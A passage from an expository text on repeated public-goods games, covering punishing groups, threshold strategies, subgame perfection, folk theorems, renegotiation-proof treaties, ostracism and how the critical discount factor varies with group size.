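This no longer holds if additional contributions become less valuable. Suppose that each of the first 60 contributions is worth 0.05 to everybody and further ones are worth nothing. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Fifty conditional cooperators on their own can cooperate at a discount factor of 0.388, as before. If 50 unconditional cooperators join them, the conditional ones cannot cooperate at any discount factor. If the conditional cooperators stopped, the benefit to each player would fall only from 3 to 2.5, and each of them would save 1 by not contributing.

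The same altered example supports Taylor's remark that neither condition (4.1) nor condition (4.3) implies the other. For all 100 players to cooperate conditionally, δ must be at least 0.333. For a punishing group of 60, the minimum is only 0.322, so when δ is between these values, the 60 can cooperate but the whole group cannot.

To find the smallest punishing group for a given discount factor in the original example, one can solve the formula for n_B:

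n_B ≥ 1 + (N − r)/(rδ)

At δ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 1 + 19/0.9, or about 22.1, so at least 23 conditional cooperators are needed. With 23, each member receives 0.15 a round, which has a present value of 1.35. A member who defects receives 1.10 at the end of round 1 and nothing afterwards, which has a present value of 0.99. With 22, cooperating has a present value of 0.90 and defecting 0.945, so every member would gain by defecting.

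Taylor adds to the same example a group of n_A players who punish for a limited time and then cooperate again. His inequality for players using B_n is n_A + 1.186n_B ≥ 26.22. If n_A = 0, this gives n_B ≥ 22.1.

Less patient players need a much larger punishing group. The minimum size rises to 39 at δ = 0.5 and to 96 at δ = 0.2, where almost everyone has to be a conditional cooperator. At δ = 0.9, more than three quarters of the population can free ride without endangering cooperation among the rest.

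### The smallest group worth joining

The punishing group must have more than N/r members, however patient the players are. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side of the last formula approaches 1 + (N − r)/r, which is N/r. In the example, N/r is 20, the group size at which contributors just break even.

When a member of the punishing group defects and the others stop contributing in response, the defector loses the benefit of the whole group's contributions, their own included, which is worth rn_B/N a round, but saves the cost of contributing, which is 1 a round. If n_B is no larger than N/r, the saving is at least as large as the loss, so the defector is no worse off in any later round. No later loss offsets the immediate gain from defecting, so greater patience cannot make cooperation worthwhile.

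Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) had introduced a similar minimum, k, in a one-round setting. It is the smallest number of people who are better off cooperating while everyone else defects than they would be if everyone defected. In the present notation, k is the smallest number for which f(k − 1) is larger than g(0), which is 21 in the example.

If there are no unconditional cooperators, k is also the size of the smallest punishing group that can cooperate at some discount factor below 1, because the ratio in condition (4.3) is then below 1 exactly when f(m − 1) is larger than g(0), which is the comparison that defines k. In the example, a group of 21 needs a discount factor of 0.95.

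But a group of size k is not necessarily stable, because its members can still gain by leaving if the others stay. Schelling mentions an enforceable contract, coercion and a golden rule as ways of keeping people in such a coalition. In Taylor's model, the members' threat to stop cooperating keeps them in, and the group must be large enough for that threat to outweigh the gain from one round of free riding. The group needs two more members than k at δ = 0.9, and eighteen more at δ = 0.5.

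The other difference is that k counts all cooperators, while deterrence depends only on the conditional ones. Consider 15 conditional and 15 unconditional cooperators. Their total of 30 is well above k, and each receives 0.50 a round, compared with 0 under universal defection. However, a conditional cooperator who defects will still receive 0.75 a round from the 15 unconditional contributions after the other conditional cooperators have stopped, so no discount factor can deter defection.

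Schelling made a similar point about a first coalition that commits itself to cooperating. He observed that such a coalition can be too large, because the outsiders may then get more by free riding on it than they would if everyone cooperated, and so have no reason to form a coalition of their own. This is the same comparison between g(n_C) and f(N − 1) as in condition (4.2). In the example, once 80 people have committed themselves, the remaining 20 cannot gain by joining in, even if they can make a binding agreement with one another. Schelling added that the first coalition could still bring in some or all of the outsiders by threatening to disband, which would make its cooperation conditional on what they do.

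Taylor objected that including k in the definition of the game made the definition narrower than his own and partly removed the dilemma, because fewer than N people could then gain by cooperating. This criticism seems mistaken. Schelling expressly allowed k to equal the whole population, in which case only universal cooperation is worthwhile. He also required payoffs not to fall as more people cooperate. Given that requirement and the advantage of defecting, a suitable k exists whenever universal cooperation is better than universal defection, which is Taylor's own second condition.

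### When one member's threshold is different

So far all the conditional cooperators have had the same threshold, which makes it easy to say who belongs to the punishing group. Return to the 30 conditional cooperators and 70 defectors, and suppose that 29 of the 30 have a threshold of 29. The threshold of the thirtieth member can then be varied:

| Threshold of the thirtieth member | If one of the others defects for good | Critical discount factor |
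|---|---|---|
| 29 | the thirtieth stops in round 2 | 0.655 |
| 1 to 28 | the thirtieth stops in round 3 | 0.663 |
| 0 | the thirtieth never stops | 0.679 |
| 30 or more | cooperation collapses without any defection | none |

A somewhat tolerant member does little harm here. When one of the others defects, the tolerant member sees 28 people contribute in round 1 and so contributes again in round 2. The 28 strict members stop in round 2, so the tolerant member sees no other contributors and stops in round 3. The defector gets one extra contribution, worth 0.05, which raises the critical discount factor only slightly.

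Whether the tolerant member stops at all can depend on who else is in the group. Suppose ten unconditional cooperators join, and the 29 strict members raise their thresholds to 39 to match. If the tolerant member, the thirtieth conditional cooperator, has a threshold of 10 or less, the ten unconditional contributions are enough to keep this player contributing for ever. The player then deters defection no more than an unconditional cooperator does, and the critical discount factor is 0.679. Each player's threshold alone is therefore not enough to determine the size of the punishing group, which also depends on what every player would see in the rounds after a defection.

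A member whose threshold is too high does far more damage than a tolerant one. If the thirtieth member has a threshold of 30, the 29 other contributors in round 1 are too few, and that member stops contributing in round 2. Each of the remaining 29 then sees only 28 others contributing and stops in round 3.

They could protect themselves by lowering their thresholds to 28 and carrying on without the thirtieth member. Cooperation among the 29 would then last, but the thirtieth member's initial contribution would have achieved nothing, and that player would have done better to defect from the start. Taylor leaves open whether some mixtures of thresholds above and below m − 1 are equilibria, but there can be no equilibrium in which a conditional cooperator has a threshold above m − 1. Such a player stops in round 2, and others may follow. Any player among the last to stop could have stopped a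 round earlier without affecting those who go on cooperating, because they need only one another's contributions. The last contribution therefore lowers that player's own payoff and brings no response, so the player would do better to withhold it.

The strategies can form an equilibrium even if most members have thresholds below m − 1. Suppose that three of the 30 members are strict, with a threshold of 29, and the other 27 are tolerant, with a threshold of 28, so they overlook one defection. If a strict member defects for good, the other two strict members stop contributing in round 2. The 27 tolerant members continue in round 2, but each sees only 26 others contributing and stops in round 3. The defector receives 1.45 in round 1, 1.35 in round 2 and nothing thereafter. A discount factor of about 0.803 is enough to deter this, compared with 0.655 if all 30 are strict.

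With two strict members instead of three, cooperation is impossible at any discount factor. One strict member can defect in round 1 and contribute again in round 2. The other stops contributing for round 2, but the 28 tolerant members and the returning defector all contribute. That is enough to satisfy everybody, so full cooperation resumes in round 3. The defector gains 0.95 in round 1, loses only 0.05 in round 2, and can do the same again.

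### How a punishing group can shrink unnoticed

As long as nobody defects, strict and tolerant members behave identically. This matters if people's strategies can change over time. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) studies this possibility with the same threshold strategies and kind of linear payoffs. In their model, groups form at random from a large population, and strategies that earn more become more common.

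When everyone has the same threshold, their results match Taylor's. Only the strictest threshold keeps out defectors, and the probability that the game continues must meet his condition for universal cooperation. But a strict population has no protection against more tolerant players. They earn exactly as much as everyone else while there are no defectors, so their numbers can increase by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can enter.

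Suppose the members of a fixed group of 100, with r = 5 and δ = 0.9, switch one at a time from strict conditional cooperation to unconditional cooperation. The first 77 switches change nobody's payoff and give nobody a reason to defect, since 23 conditional cooperators remain, the minimum given by the formula for the punishing group. After the next switch there are 22, and each of them can gain by defecting. Up to that point, the group behaves exactly as 100 strict conditional cooperators would.

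Occasional mistakes can stop this drift, according to Choi and Huhh. If a cooperator accidentally fails to contribute, the strict players stop contributing in the next round, while a tolerant one contributes alone and bears the loss. Strict players then earn more than tolerant ones even without deliberate defectors, and their strategy can become stable against the tolerant ones as well. Mistakes can also help an entirely tolerant population. A deliberate defector uses up some of the group's tolerance, so fewer accidents are needed to end the cooperation that benefits the defector.

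The drawback is that cooperation ends sooner when players make mistakes. If each of N strict cooperators fails to contribute with probability ε in any round, the expected number of cooperative rounds falls from 1/(1 − δ) to 1/[1 − (1 − ε)ᴺδ], where δ is the probability that the game continues. For 100 players with δ = 0.9, a 1% error rate reduces the expected number from 10 to about 1.5.

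## Which punishments are credible, and how the results relate to the folk theorem

In a strict group, a single missed contribution ends cooperation for good, even if the player never meant to defect. A milder alternative is to punish for a while and then resume cooperating.

### Punishments that end

Taylor extends a strategy that the economist Martin Shubik discussed for two players. A player begins as under B_n. The first time the number of other cooperators falls below n, the player defects for k rounds and then cooperates once, whatever the others have just done. If the number falls below n again, the next punishment lasts k + l rounds, the one after that k + 2l, and so on. As k grows without limit, the strategy approaches grim trigger, which punishes the first offence forever.

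In the example with N = 100, r = 5 and δ = 0.9, let k = 3 and l = 1. Suppose that n_A players use this strategy with a threshold of n_A − 1, and that the rest always defect. A member who switches to permanent defection will find the others cooperating in rounds 1, 5, 10, 16 and so on. The defector receives 0.05(n_A − 1) in each of those rounds and nothing in between. The discounted number of such rounds is

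S = δ + δ⁵ + δ¹⁰ + δ¹⁶ + … ≈ 2.17

Against endless punishment it would be only 0.9. Permanent defection doesn't pay if

9(0.05n_A − 1) ≥ 2.17 × 0.05(n_A − 1)

which gives n_A ≥ 26.04. Taylor concludes that 27 such players are enough, compared with 23 who use B_n.

The correct number is 28, because a member of a group of 27 can gain by defecting just once. Each member of that group receives 0.35 a round. Someone who defects in round 1 and cooperates again from round 5 gains 0.95 immediately and loses 0.35 in each of the three rounds between. Discounted to round 1, the loss is 0.35 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 0.85. Taylor had argued that if defecting is the best choice the first time, it will be the best choice again whenever the others return to cooperation. That is true when all punishments have the same length, but with l = 1 a second defection is punished for four rounds instead of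 three, so a player may do best to defect once and then stop. Lengthening the later punishments therefore does not deter a first defection. With 28 members, each receives 0.40 a round, and the discounted loss over three rounds is about 0.98, which is enough to deter a single defection.

A longer first punishment allows a smaller group. At δ = 0.9, twelve rounds of punishment are enough for a group of 23.

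Now suppose that all 100 players cooperate, and that any defection leads everyone, including the offender, to defect for k rounds before they all cooperate again. The offender gains g(N − 1) − f(N − 1) once and loses f(N − 1) − g(0) in each of the next k rounds. Defecting doesn't pay if

g(N − 1) − f(N − 1) ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)[f(N − 1) − g(0)]

With r = 5 the gain is 0.95 and the loss is 4 a round. With r = 2 they are 0.98 and 1. The critical discount factors are:

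| Rounds of punishment, k | r = 5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 0.193 | 0.537 |
| Endless | 0.192 | 0.495 |

When r = 5, endless punishment is hardly better than three rounds, because players whose discount factor only just meets the requirement care very little about later rounds. The length of the punishment matters more when cooperation is worth less. At r = 1.5, a single round cannot deter even the most patient player, because defecting gains 0.985 and the punishment takes away only 0.5.

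### Subgame perfection

These calculations test whether a player gains by defecting first if the others respond as announced. Subgame perfection also requires that the players would want to follow their strategies once someone has defected, which the calculations don't test. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after some sequence of past choices, including sequences that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies. The strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

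When there are three or more players, B_n with the threshold N − 1 fails this test at every discount factor. If one of the 100 players defects in round 1, B_n requires that player to cooperate in round 2, while the others defect from then on. The offender does better by defecting again, because cooperating yields −0.95 in round 2 instead of 0 and brings no later gain.

With four or more players, the only problem is what B_n prescribes for the offender. The others have no reason to change their response, since each expects the rest to keep defecting.

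Tit-for-tat between two players fails for a different reason. After one defection, the two players take turns at defecting. Taylor shows that a pair of tit-for-tat players who start out of step in this way are in equilibrium only if

(w − z)/(y − w) ≤ δ ≤ (y − x)/(x − z)

With Axelrod's payoffs, this means a δ between 0.25 and 2/3. But tit-for-tat sustains steady cooperation only if δ is at least 2/3, so it meets both conditions only when δ is exactly 2/3. Above that value, a player who has just suffered a defection would rather overlook it than retaliate.

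Grim trigger is credible because, once anyone has defected, each player expects everyone else to defect in every later round, and the best reply is to defect as well. Before any defection, the requirement is condition (4.1), so the critical discount factor in the example is still 0.192.

Endless punishment is credible only if players count their own defections as well as other people's. In Taylor's version, players count only the others' choices, so the offender cooperates alone in round 2, as under B_n. B_n also becomes credible if each player cooperates only when all N players, including that player, cooperated in the previous round. Joint punishments of k rounds are credible too, because everyone is making their best choice for the round and nobody can shorten the punishment by cooperating early.

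A punishing group within a larger population can make its threat credible in the same way, with each member counting all the members' contributions. But mixtures that include unconditional cooperators are still not subgame perfect, even where they satisfy condition (4.3). Once the conditional cooperators have stopped for good, each unconditional cooperator contributes 1 a round and gets back only 0.05 of it, and nobody would react if that player stopped too.

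Taylor agreed with Shubik that endless punishment is an "implausible" threat. He found punishments of limited length more plausible, and tit-for-tat more plausible still. This preference is hard to defend for groups, because a defection against players who use B_n, the group version of tit-for-tat, with the highest threshold also ends cooperation permanently. No individual has a reason to stop punishing while the others continue. A group that dislikes endless punishment can also limit it to three rounds, which raises the critical discount factor in the example only from 0.192 to 0.193. The objection to endless punishment is stronger if all the players can decide together to end a punishment.

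### The folk theorems

Economists had meanwhile been studying, more generally, which outcomes patient players can sustain in any repeated game. The answers are known as folk theorems because the basic result circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. According to the classical version, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. This version requires only a Nash equilibrium, so the punishments need not be credible.

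In 1971 James Friedman used a simpler punishment. Suppose an outcome gives every player more than they would get in some equilibrium of the stage game. The players keep to the outcome until someone departs from it, and then play that equilibrium forever. If they are patient enough, nobody departs. Friedman claimed only that his strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that they are also subgame perfect.

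Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to outcomes that are worse than every stage-game equilibrium but better than the minimax payoffs. This is harder because holding someone to their minimax payoff may hurt the punishers more than the offender. Threatening anyone who fails to punish with an even longer punishment may not solve this, because players discount later rounds, so a longer punishment is not always much harsher.

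In the two-player solution, each player holds the other to the minimax level for a fixed number of rounds, and they start again if either deviates. With three or more players, the others punish the offender just long enough to cancel the offender's gain. Afterwards, every other player who did their part in the punishment receives a small bonus in every round.

Players can be rewarded for carrying out a punishment only if their payoffs can rise without the offender's rising too. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who always receive the same payoff. Two of them can hold the third to 0 in the stage game, but no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4 at any discount factor below 1.

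None of these additions is necessary in Taylor's game, because Friedman's simple punishment there is universal defection, which is already the harshest available. Punishers' incentives become a problem when a group uses sanctions that lower the payoff of whoever imposes them.

A folk theorem establishes that some equilibrium supports a given outcome when δ is close enough to 1. Taylor instead takes particular strategies and payoffs and works out exactly which discount factors are sufficient. In the example with 100 players, the folk theorem implies that everyone can cooperate if they are patient enough, whether r is 1.1 or 5. Condition (4.1) gives a critical discount factor of 0.908 for r = 1.1 and 0.192 for r = 5. It also shows which payoffs affect this value and by how much.

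The folk theorem covers far more patterns of behaviour than Taylor examined, including some that waste most of the possible benefit. Suppose that all 100 players contribute only in every tenth round, and that any failure to do so leads to permanent defection. A defector gains 0.95 immediately and loses 4 in every tenth round after that. This pattern is an equilibrium if δ¹⁰ is at least 0.192, or δ at least 0.848. At δ = 0.9, the same players could therefore cooperate in every round, in one round out of ten, or never, all in equilibrium.

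### When nobody knows the exact discount factor

Some folk-theorem equilibria require strategies tailored to the exact value of δ. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask which equilibria remain without such tailoring. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies must be optimal at every discount factor above some level. The name comes from David Blackwell's 1962 criterion for a single decision-maker.

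The requirement makes sense when people are unsure how long their group will last, and in games between countries or political parties. The members of a party may differ in patience, but if they are all patient enough, they will agree that the party's strategy is right.

Cavounidis and colleagues find that a folk theorem still holds when everyone can see all past choices, though it covers somewhat fewer outcomes in some games. The difficulty arises when punishers have to choose at random between several actions, because they will do so only if all the actions are equally good for them. If some actions give a lower payoff in the current round, later payoffs must make up the difference exactly, and the compensation needed depends on δ.

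The prisoner's dilemma does not need such punishments. Grim trigger sustains universal cooperation in the example at a discount factor of 0.192 and at every higher value, so players need to know only that everyone is at least that patient. But with Axelrod's payoffs, the strategies of the out-of-step tit-for-tat players stop being an equilibrium above 0.667, so they cannot form a Blackwell equilibrium. Patient players could still take turns defecting if they enforced the arrangement with grim trigger.

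### Would the punishers rather forgive?

Subgame perfection requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. After a defection under grim trigger, each of the 100 players gets 0 in every round, although each would get 4 if they all cooperated again. No single player can restart cooperation, but if the players can talk to one another, they might all agree to forgive the defector, and a player who expects this has little to fear from defecting.

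In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998; published in a journal in 1999 as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*), Barrett applies this objection to treaties. He argues that because diplomats meet face to face, carrying out a treaty's threats must be in the interest of the punishing countries as a group as well as individually. He finds this assumption less compelling for firms in an illegal cartel, which may be unable to negotiate openly.

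In his model, an offender makes amends by cooperating while all the others defect, after which everyone cooperates again. The others must do at least as well by punishing as they would by forgiving the offender immediately. In the example with shared benefits, each punisher receives r/N from the offender's contribution, compared with r − 1 if they all cooperate. The condition is therefore

r/N ≥ r − 1, or r ≤ N/(N − 1)

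With 100 players, r can be at most about 1.01, so each player gains no more than about 0.01 a round from full cooperation. With three players the limit is 1.5, so a group of three with r = 2 is too large. If each contribution is worth 0.05 to each player regardless of group size, at most 21 players can cooperate in this way. Greater patience does not raise any of these limits.

Barrett concludes that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. What counts as small depends on the problem, and the limit may be below three countries in one case and 200 or more in another. A treaty among all the world's countries can be self-enforcing only when the total gain from cooperating is small.

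The objection assumes that forgiveness leads back to lasting cooperation. A fresh start is worth 4 a round only if the players expect the next defection to be punished, and they have just seen this one go unpunished. If forgiving once makes everyone expect forgiveness in future, the players have a reason to punish this defection.

Another answer is to let fewer players punish. Suppose that one of the 100 players defects, and that in the next round the offender and 79 others contribute while 20 designated punishers do not. Each punisher loses 20 contributions worth 0.05 each but saves the cost of 1, so it receives 4, the same as under full cooperation, and gains nothing by forgiving. The offender receives 3 instead of 4, which offsets the earlier gain of 0.95 if δ is at least 0.95.

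The punishment works only if there are exactly 20 punishers. With 21, even the punishers would rather forgive the offender. Nineteen are too few to deter anyone, because the offender loses only 0.95, one round after gaining the same amount, and discounting always makes the later loss worth less than the gain.

The 79 other contributors also receive only 3 in the punishment round and would prefer to skip it. The arrangement is nevertheless weakly renegotiation-proof, which means that the strategies never lead to a situation that all players would give up for another one the strategies allow. This protection against renegotiation raises the required discount factor from 0.192 to 0.95. It also requires the players to know who defected, whereas B_n requires them only to count contributions.

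Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006) develop this idea in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, finding that two regional treaties can sustain cooperation among more countries than one global treaty. If only the members of the offender's own treaty punish, the limit on membership applies to each treaty separately. With an individual benefit of 0.05, two treaties could have 42 members in total, compared with 21 for one.

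In those models, each country either cuts emissions or does not. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, let countries choose how much to cut. They show that an efficient agreement among all countries can always be weakly renegotiation-proof if the discount factor is high enough. Countries then need not choose between an ambitious treaty with few members and a modest one with many.

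### Expelling the offender

A group can also avoid most of the losses that punishment causes by directing it at the offender alone. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* opens with a parable about a tribe that shares the meat from its group hunts with everyone, so nobody bothers to hunt. The elders decide to drive out anyone who skips the hunt. The next day a strong man named Uurguu skips it, then argues that the others will all have more meat if they keep him and let him hunt tomorrow, but the tribe expels him at once.

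Uurguu's argument is the argument for renegotiation. David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen answer it by considering each tribe member's incentives. In their model, one vote is enough to exclude an offender for a round, and a member who fails to vote against an offender becomes an offender too. As long as others vote to expel Uurguu, a member who refuses cannot save him and will be expelled too.

The threat of expulsion works even when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody cooperates in that round, and by assumption group size makes no difference in that case, so the members lose nothing by expelling someone just before it. Since being outside the group is worse than belonging to an uncooperative one, the threat deters defection in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

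Suppose that each contribution is worth 0.05 to every member of a group of 100, and that a defector is excluded for one round, with a payoff of −1.5. In the endless game, a defector gains 0.95 and then gets −1.5 instead of the 4 from full cooperation, a loss of 5.5. A discount factor δ of 0.173 is enough to deter this. If players know which round is last, a player who defects in the second-to-last round loses only 1.5 from exclusion, so δ must be at least 0.633.

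While the offender is away, each remaining member receives 3.95 instead of 4. They have much less reason to forgive than under grim trigger, but they would all still be slightly better off if they did. If the benefits are divided among the current members, the remaining 99 still receive 4 each, so they gain nothing by forgiving the offender.

In the version with a known last round, members are exactly indifferent about expelling someone just before the end, so if expelling someone made them even slightly worse off, the threat would no longer be credible. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that "a little morality", in the form of slight satisfaction at punishing wrongdoers, would solve this problem. It would also make cooperation the only subgame perfect outcome until the last round.

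A group can ostracize an offender only if it has something to withhold. Countries cannot exclude one another from the benefits of a cleaner atmosphere, but they can restrict trade. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with countries that do not join, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change has no comparable deterrent to free riding.

Expulsion can also enforce harmful customs. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe six people who play two rounds. In each round, everyone gets 25 if all follow a custom and 100 if all abandon it. Fear of expulsion can make them follow the custom in the first round, so each gets a total of 125 instead of 200.

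## How the required discount factor changes with the size of the group

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". One of his reasons was that members of a larger group get a smaller share of what their own contributions produce. In the example with shared benefits and r = 5, a member who contributes 1 gets back 1.25 in a group of four but 0.5 in a group of ten.

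Taylor objected that Olson's argument is static, because people in it decide once how much to contribute and cannot respond later to what the others did. Taylor still expected conditional cooperation to be harder in larger groups, mainly because members find it harder to keep track of one another. If everyone can see every contribution, however large the group is, it is much less clear that members of larger groups need to be more patient.

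### How payoffs change as the group grows

Under condition (4.1), the minimum discount factor is the gain from one round of defection divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round. The number of players therefore affects it only by changing the gain or the loss.

If the group divides a fixed total benefit r, the gain from defecting is 1 − r/N. This rises towards 1 as the group grows, because defectors lose a smaller share of the benefit themselves. The loss in each later round stays at r − 1. With r = 5, the critical discount factor rises from 0.111 for 10 players to 0.192 for 100. Olson is right about the direction here, but the increase soon becomes small. The critical value never exceeds 1/r, or 0.2, so it is only slightly higher for a million players than for 100.

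Some benefits don't have to be divided. A flood warning is as useful to each household in a large town as in a small one. If each contribution is worth b to every player, whatever the size of the group, the payoffs are

f(v) = b(v + 1) − 1

g(v) = bv

This is a prisoner's dilemma if b is less than 1 and bN is more than 1. The gain from defecting is now 1 − b at every size, while the loss in each later round is bN − 1, which grows with the group. The critical discount factor is therefore

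δ = (1 − b)/[b(N − 1)]

and it falls towards 0. With b = 0.3, it is 0.259 for 10 players and 0.024 for 100.

The gain and the loss can also grow in proportion. This happens when each player deals with every other player separately but has to treat them all alike, roughly as a country does if it sets one tariff for all its trading partners. With payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation with one partner is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, let defecting against a cooperator be worth 1 + G. A lone defector with N − 1 partners then gains G(N − 1) and later loses N − 1 per round. The number of partners cancels out, so the critical discount factor is G/(1 + G) for every group size.

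| Players, N | Divided benefit, r = 5 | Undivided benefit, b = 0.3 | Separate dealings, G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.259 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.024 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.199 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

For a group of a given size, a divided benefit and an undivided one can describe the same game. For example, a hundred players with r = 5 play the same game as a hundred players with b = 0.05. The two assumptions lead to different games only when the size of the group changes.

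Many real goods lie in between. Suppose that a contribution is worth 2/√N to each player, so that as the group grows, the benefit to each player falls but the total benefit rises. The critical discount factor rises from 0.065 for 10 players to 0.067 for 16, then falls to 0.040 for 100 and 0.015 for 1,000. Crowding can also raise the critical discount factor. If additional users interfere with one another so much that the total benefit of a contribution falls from 5 with 100 users to 2 with 250, the critical discount factor rises from 0.192 to 0.498. If the total benefit falls to 1 with 500 users, the players no longer gain anything by cooperating.

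### A share of the population or a fixed number

When only part of the population cooperates, the size of the punishing group takes the place of the size of the population. With a divided benefit, the group needs at least 1 + (N − r)/(rδ) members. As N grows, this minimum approaches a constant share of the population, 1/(rδ). With r = 5 and δ = 0.9, the share is about 22%.

With an undivided benefit, the minimum is

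n_B ≥ 1 + (1 − b)/(bδ)

which doesn't contain N at all. Outsiders take nothing away from the members, so it makes no difference how many of them there are.

In the game of separate dealings, outsiders do active harm, because a cooperator loses an amount L by cooperating with someone who defects. The punishing group must again be a roughly constant share of the population. The table gives the minimum sizes at δ = 0.9, with L = 0.5 in the last column:

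| Players, N | Divided benefit, r = 5 | Undivided benefit, b = 0.3 | Separate dealings, G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 23 | 4 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 223 | 4 | 386 |

The middle column partly supports Olson, although it appears to contradict him. In a population of 1,000, four people can keep contributing, each receiving 0.2 a round while everyone else receives 1.2. If all 1,000 contributed, each would receive 299. A large population can therefore support some cooperation very easily and still fall much further short of the best outcome than a small one. The arrangement with four contributors is an equilibrium even though universal cooperation is also one at almost any discount factor.

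### When larger groups provide more

So far, every cooperator has contributed the same amount whatever the size of the group. A larger group might instead spread the cost of a fixed amount over more people, or provide more of the good because more people benefit from it. Pecorino's *The effect of group size on public good provision in a repeated game setting* (1999) examines both possibilities. When the amount of the good is fixed and utility is quasi-linear (an extra unit of private consumption is always worth the same), the critical discount factor falls to 0 as the group grows. When the group provides the best amount for its size, some discount factors below 1 still sustain cooperation in the limit. Pecorino found this for a particular quasi-linear utility function and for a Cobb-Douglas one, which multiplies powers of private and public consumption.

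An example shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose that X units of the good are worth 2√X to each person and cost 1 each. In a single round, self-interested players provide only 1 unit between them, and after any defection they return to that level for good. For N players together, the best amount is N² units, so each should contribute N. The critical discount factors are:

| Players, N | 100 units at every size | N² units |
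|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.503 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

If the group always provides 100 units, each player's contribution falls from 10 to 0.1 as the group grows from 10 to 1,000, so a player in the larger group gains little by withholding it. If the group provides the best amount, each player's contribution rises from 10 to 1,000 over the same range, and the temptation to defect grows as fast as the benefit of cooperating. A hundred players with a discount factor of 0.4 could not sustain the best amount, 10,000 units, but they could easily sustain 100.

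Ogawa and Kawachi (2006), in *Further Analysis on Public-Good Provision in a Repeated-Game Setting*, tested Pecorino's conclusion in a model of regions that compete over tax rates. With many regions, the threat of ending cooperation supports the efficient tax rate if each region's public goods substantially benefit the others, but not if these spillovers are small. This fits the simpler examples, in which a larger group helps sustain cooperation only because each additional cooperator benefits everyone else.

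Cheikbossian (2019), in *Group Cooperation against an Incumbent*, points out that Pecorino does not show that the critical value moves steadily in one direction as the group grows. Cheikbossian obtains a steady decline in a different setting, where a group competes with a single opponent for a prize that all its members would enjoy, as when environmental organizations lobby for a new law. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If everyone values the prize equally and a defection ends cooperation for good, the critical discount factor is 0.417 for a group of three, 0.173 for ten and 0.020 for a hundred.

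The effect of group size reverses if members can renegotiate after a defection. In Cheikbossian's model, large groups need more patience than small ones to cooperate, though even very large groups can do so. The effect of size therefore depends on both the group's payoffs and the punishments it can credibly use.

### Groups that can be too small

People may also want a larger group because they can't always contribute. Wang and Zudenkova (2016), in *Non-monotonic group-size effect in repeated provision of public goods*, study members who sometimes can't. For instance, a programmer may not know how to fix a particular fault, or a member of a file-sharing network may have nothing new to share.

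In the basic model of *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (2014), each member has probability q of being able to contribute in any round, and one contribution is enough to provide the good. The members see only whether someone provided it. If nobody did, they all stop contributing, either for a fixed number of rounds or permanently.

When a group gains a member, someone who can't contribute this round is more likely to find another member who can, so keeping the group together is worth more. But a member who could contribute and doesn't is also more likely to get away with it, because someone else will probably provide the good.

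Consider the case in which a contribution costs c, is worth u to each member who was unable to contribute, and is worth nothing extra to those who were able. Let α = (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹, the probability that none of a member's N − 1 companions is able to contribute. With endless punishment, cooperation requires

δ ≥ 1/(1 + α[(1 − α)(1 − q)u/c − 1])

provided that the expression in square brackets is positive. With q = 0.2, u = 10 and c = 1, the critical discount factor first falls and then rises:

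| Members, N | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.396 |
| 10 | 0.557 |
| 20 | 0.910 |

Five is the best size in this example. In a group of two, each member can rarely rely on the other. In a group of twenty, a defection has only about a 1.4% chance of leaving the group without the good, so almost no defector suffers any consequence.

Size doesn't always have this effect. Every additional member makes cooperation harder if contributing lowers a member's payoff by little enough and, in this example, if members are able to contribute more than half the time. Wang and Zudenkova find that the main pattern can still hold when members take turns and stop after one contribution, and when several contributions produce more of the good than one. But large groups have difficulty in the basic model because members can't see who was able to contribute and who did. If they could,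 another member's contribution would not conceal a defection.

### When some players are less patient than others

When players differ in patience, group size matters even if the payoffs make cooperation no easier or harder in large groups than in small ones. Universal cooperation requires even the least patient player's discount factor to reach the critical value. If 1% of people are too impatient and groups form at random, the chance that a group contains no such person is 90% for ten members, 37% for a hundred and practically zero for a thousand.

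A punishing group does not have to include impatient people, so cooperation may be more likely in a large group than in a small one. Take the divided benefit with r = 5, and suppose that 30% of people have a discount factor of 0.9 while the rest care only about the present. Cooperation then requires at least 3 patient people in a group of 10, 23 in a group of 100 and 223 in a group of 1,000. A random group of 10 has enough with a probability of about 62%, a group of 100 with a probability of about 95%, and a group of 1,000 almost certainly. If only 20% of people are patient, the three probabilities are about 32%, 26% and 4%. The share of patient people in a large group is usually close to the share in the population, so the chance of cooperation depends on whether that share is above or below 22%.

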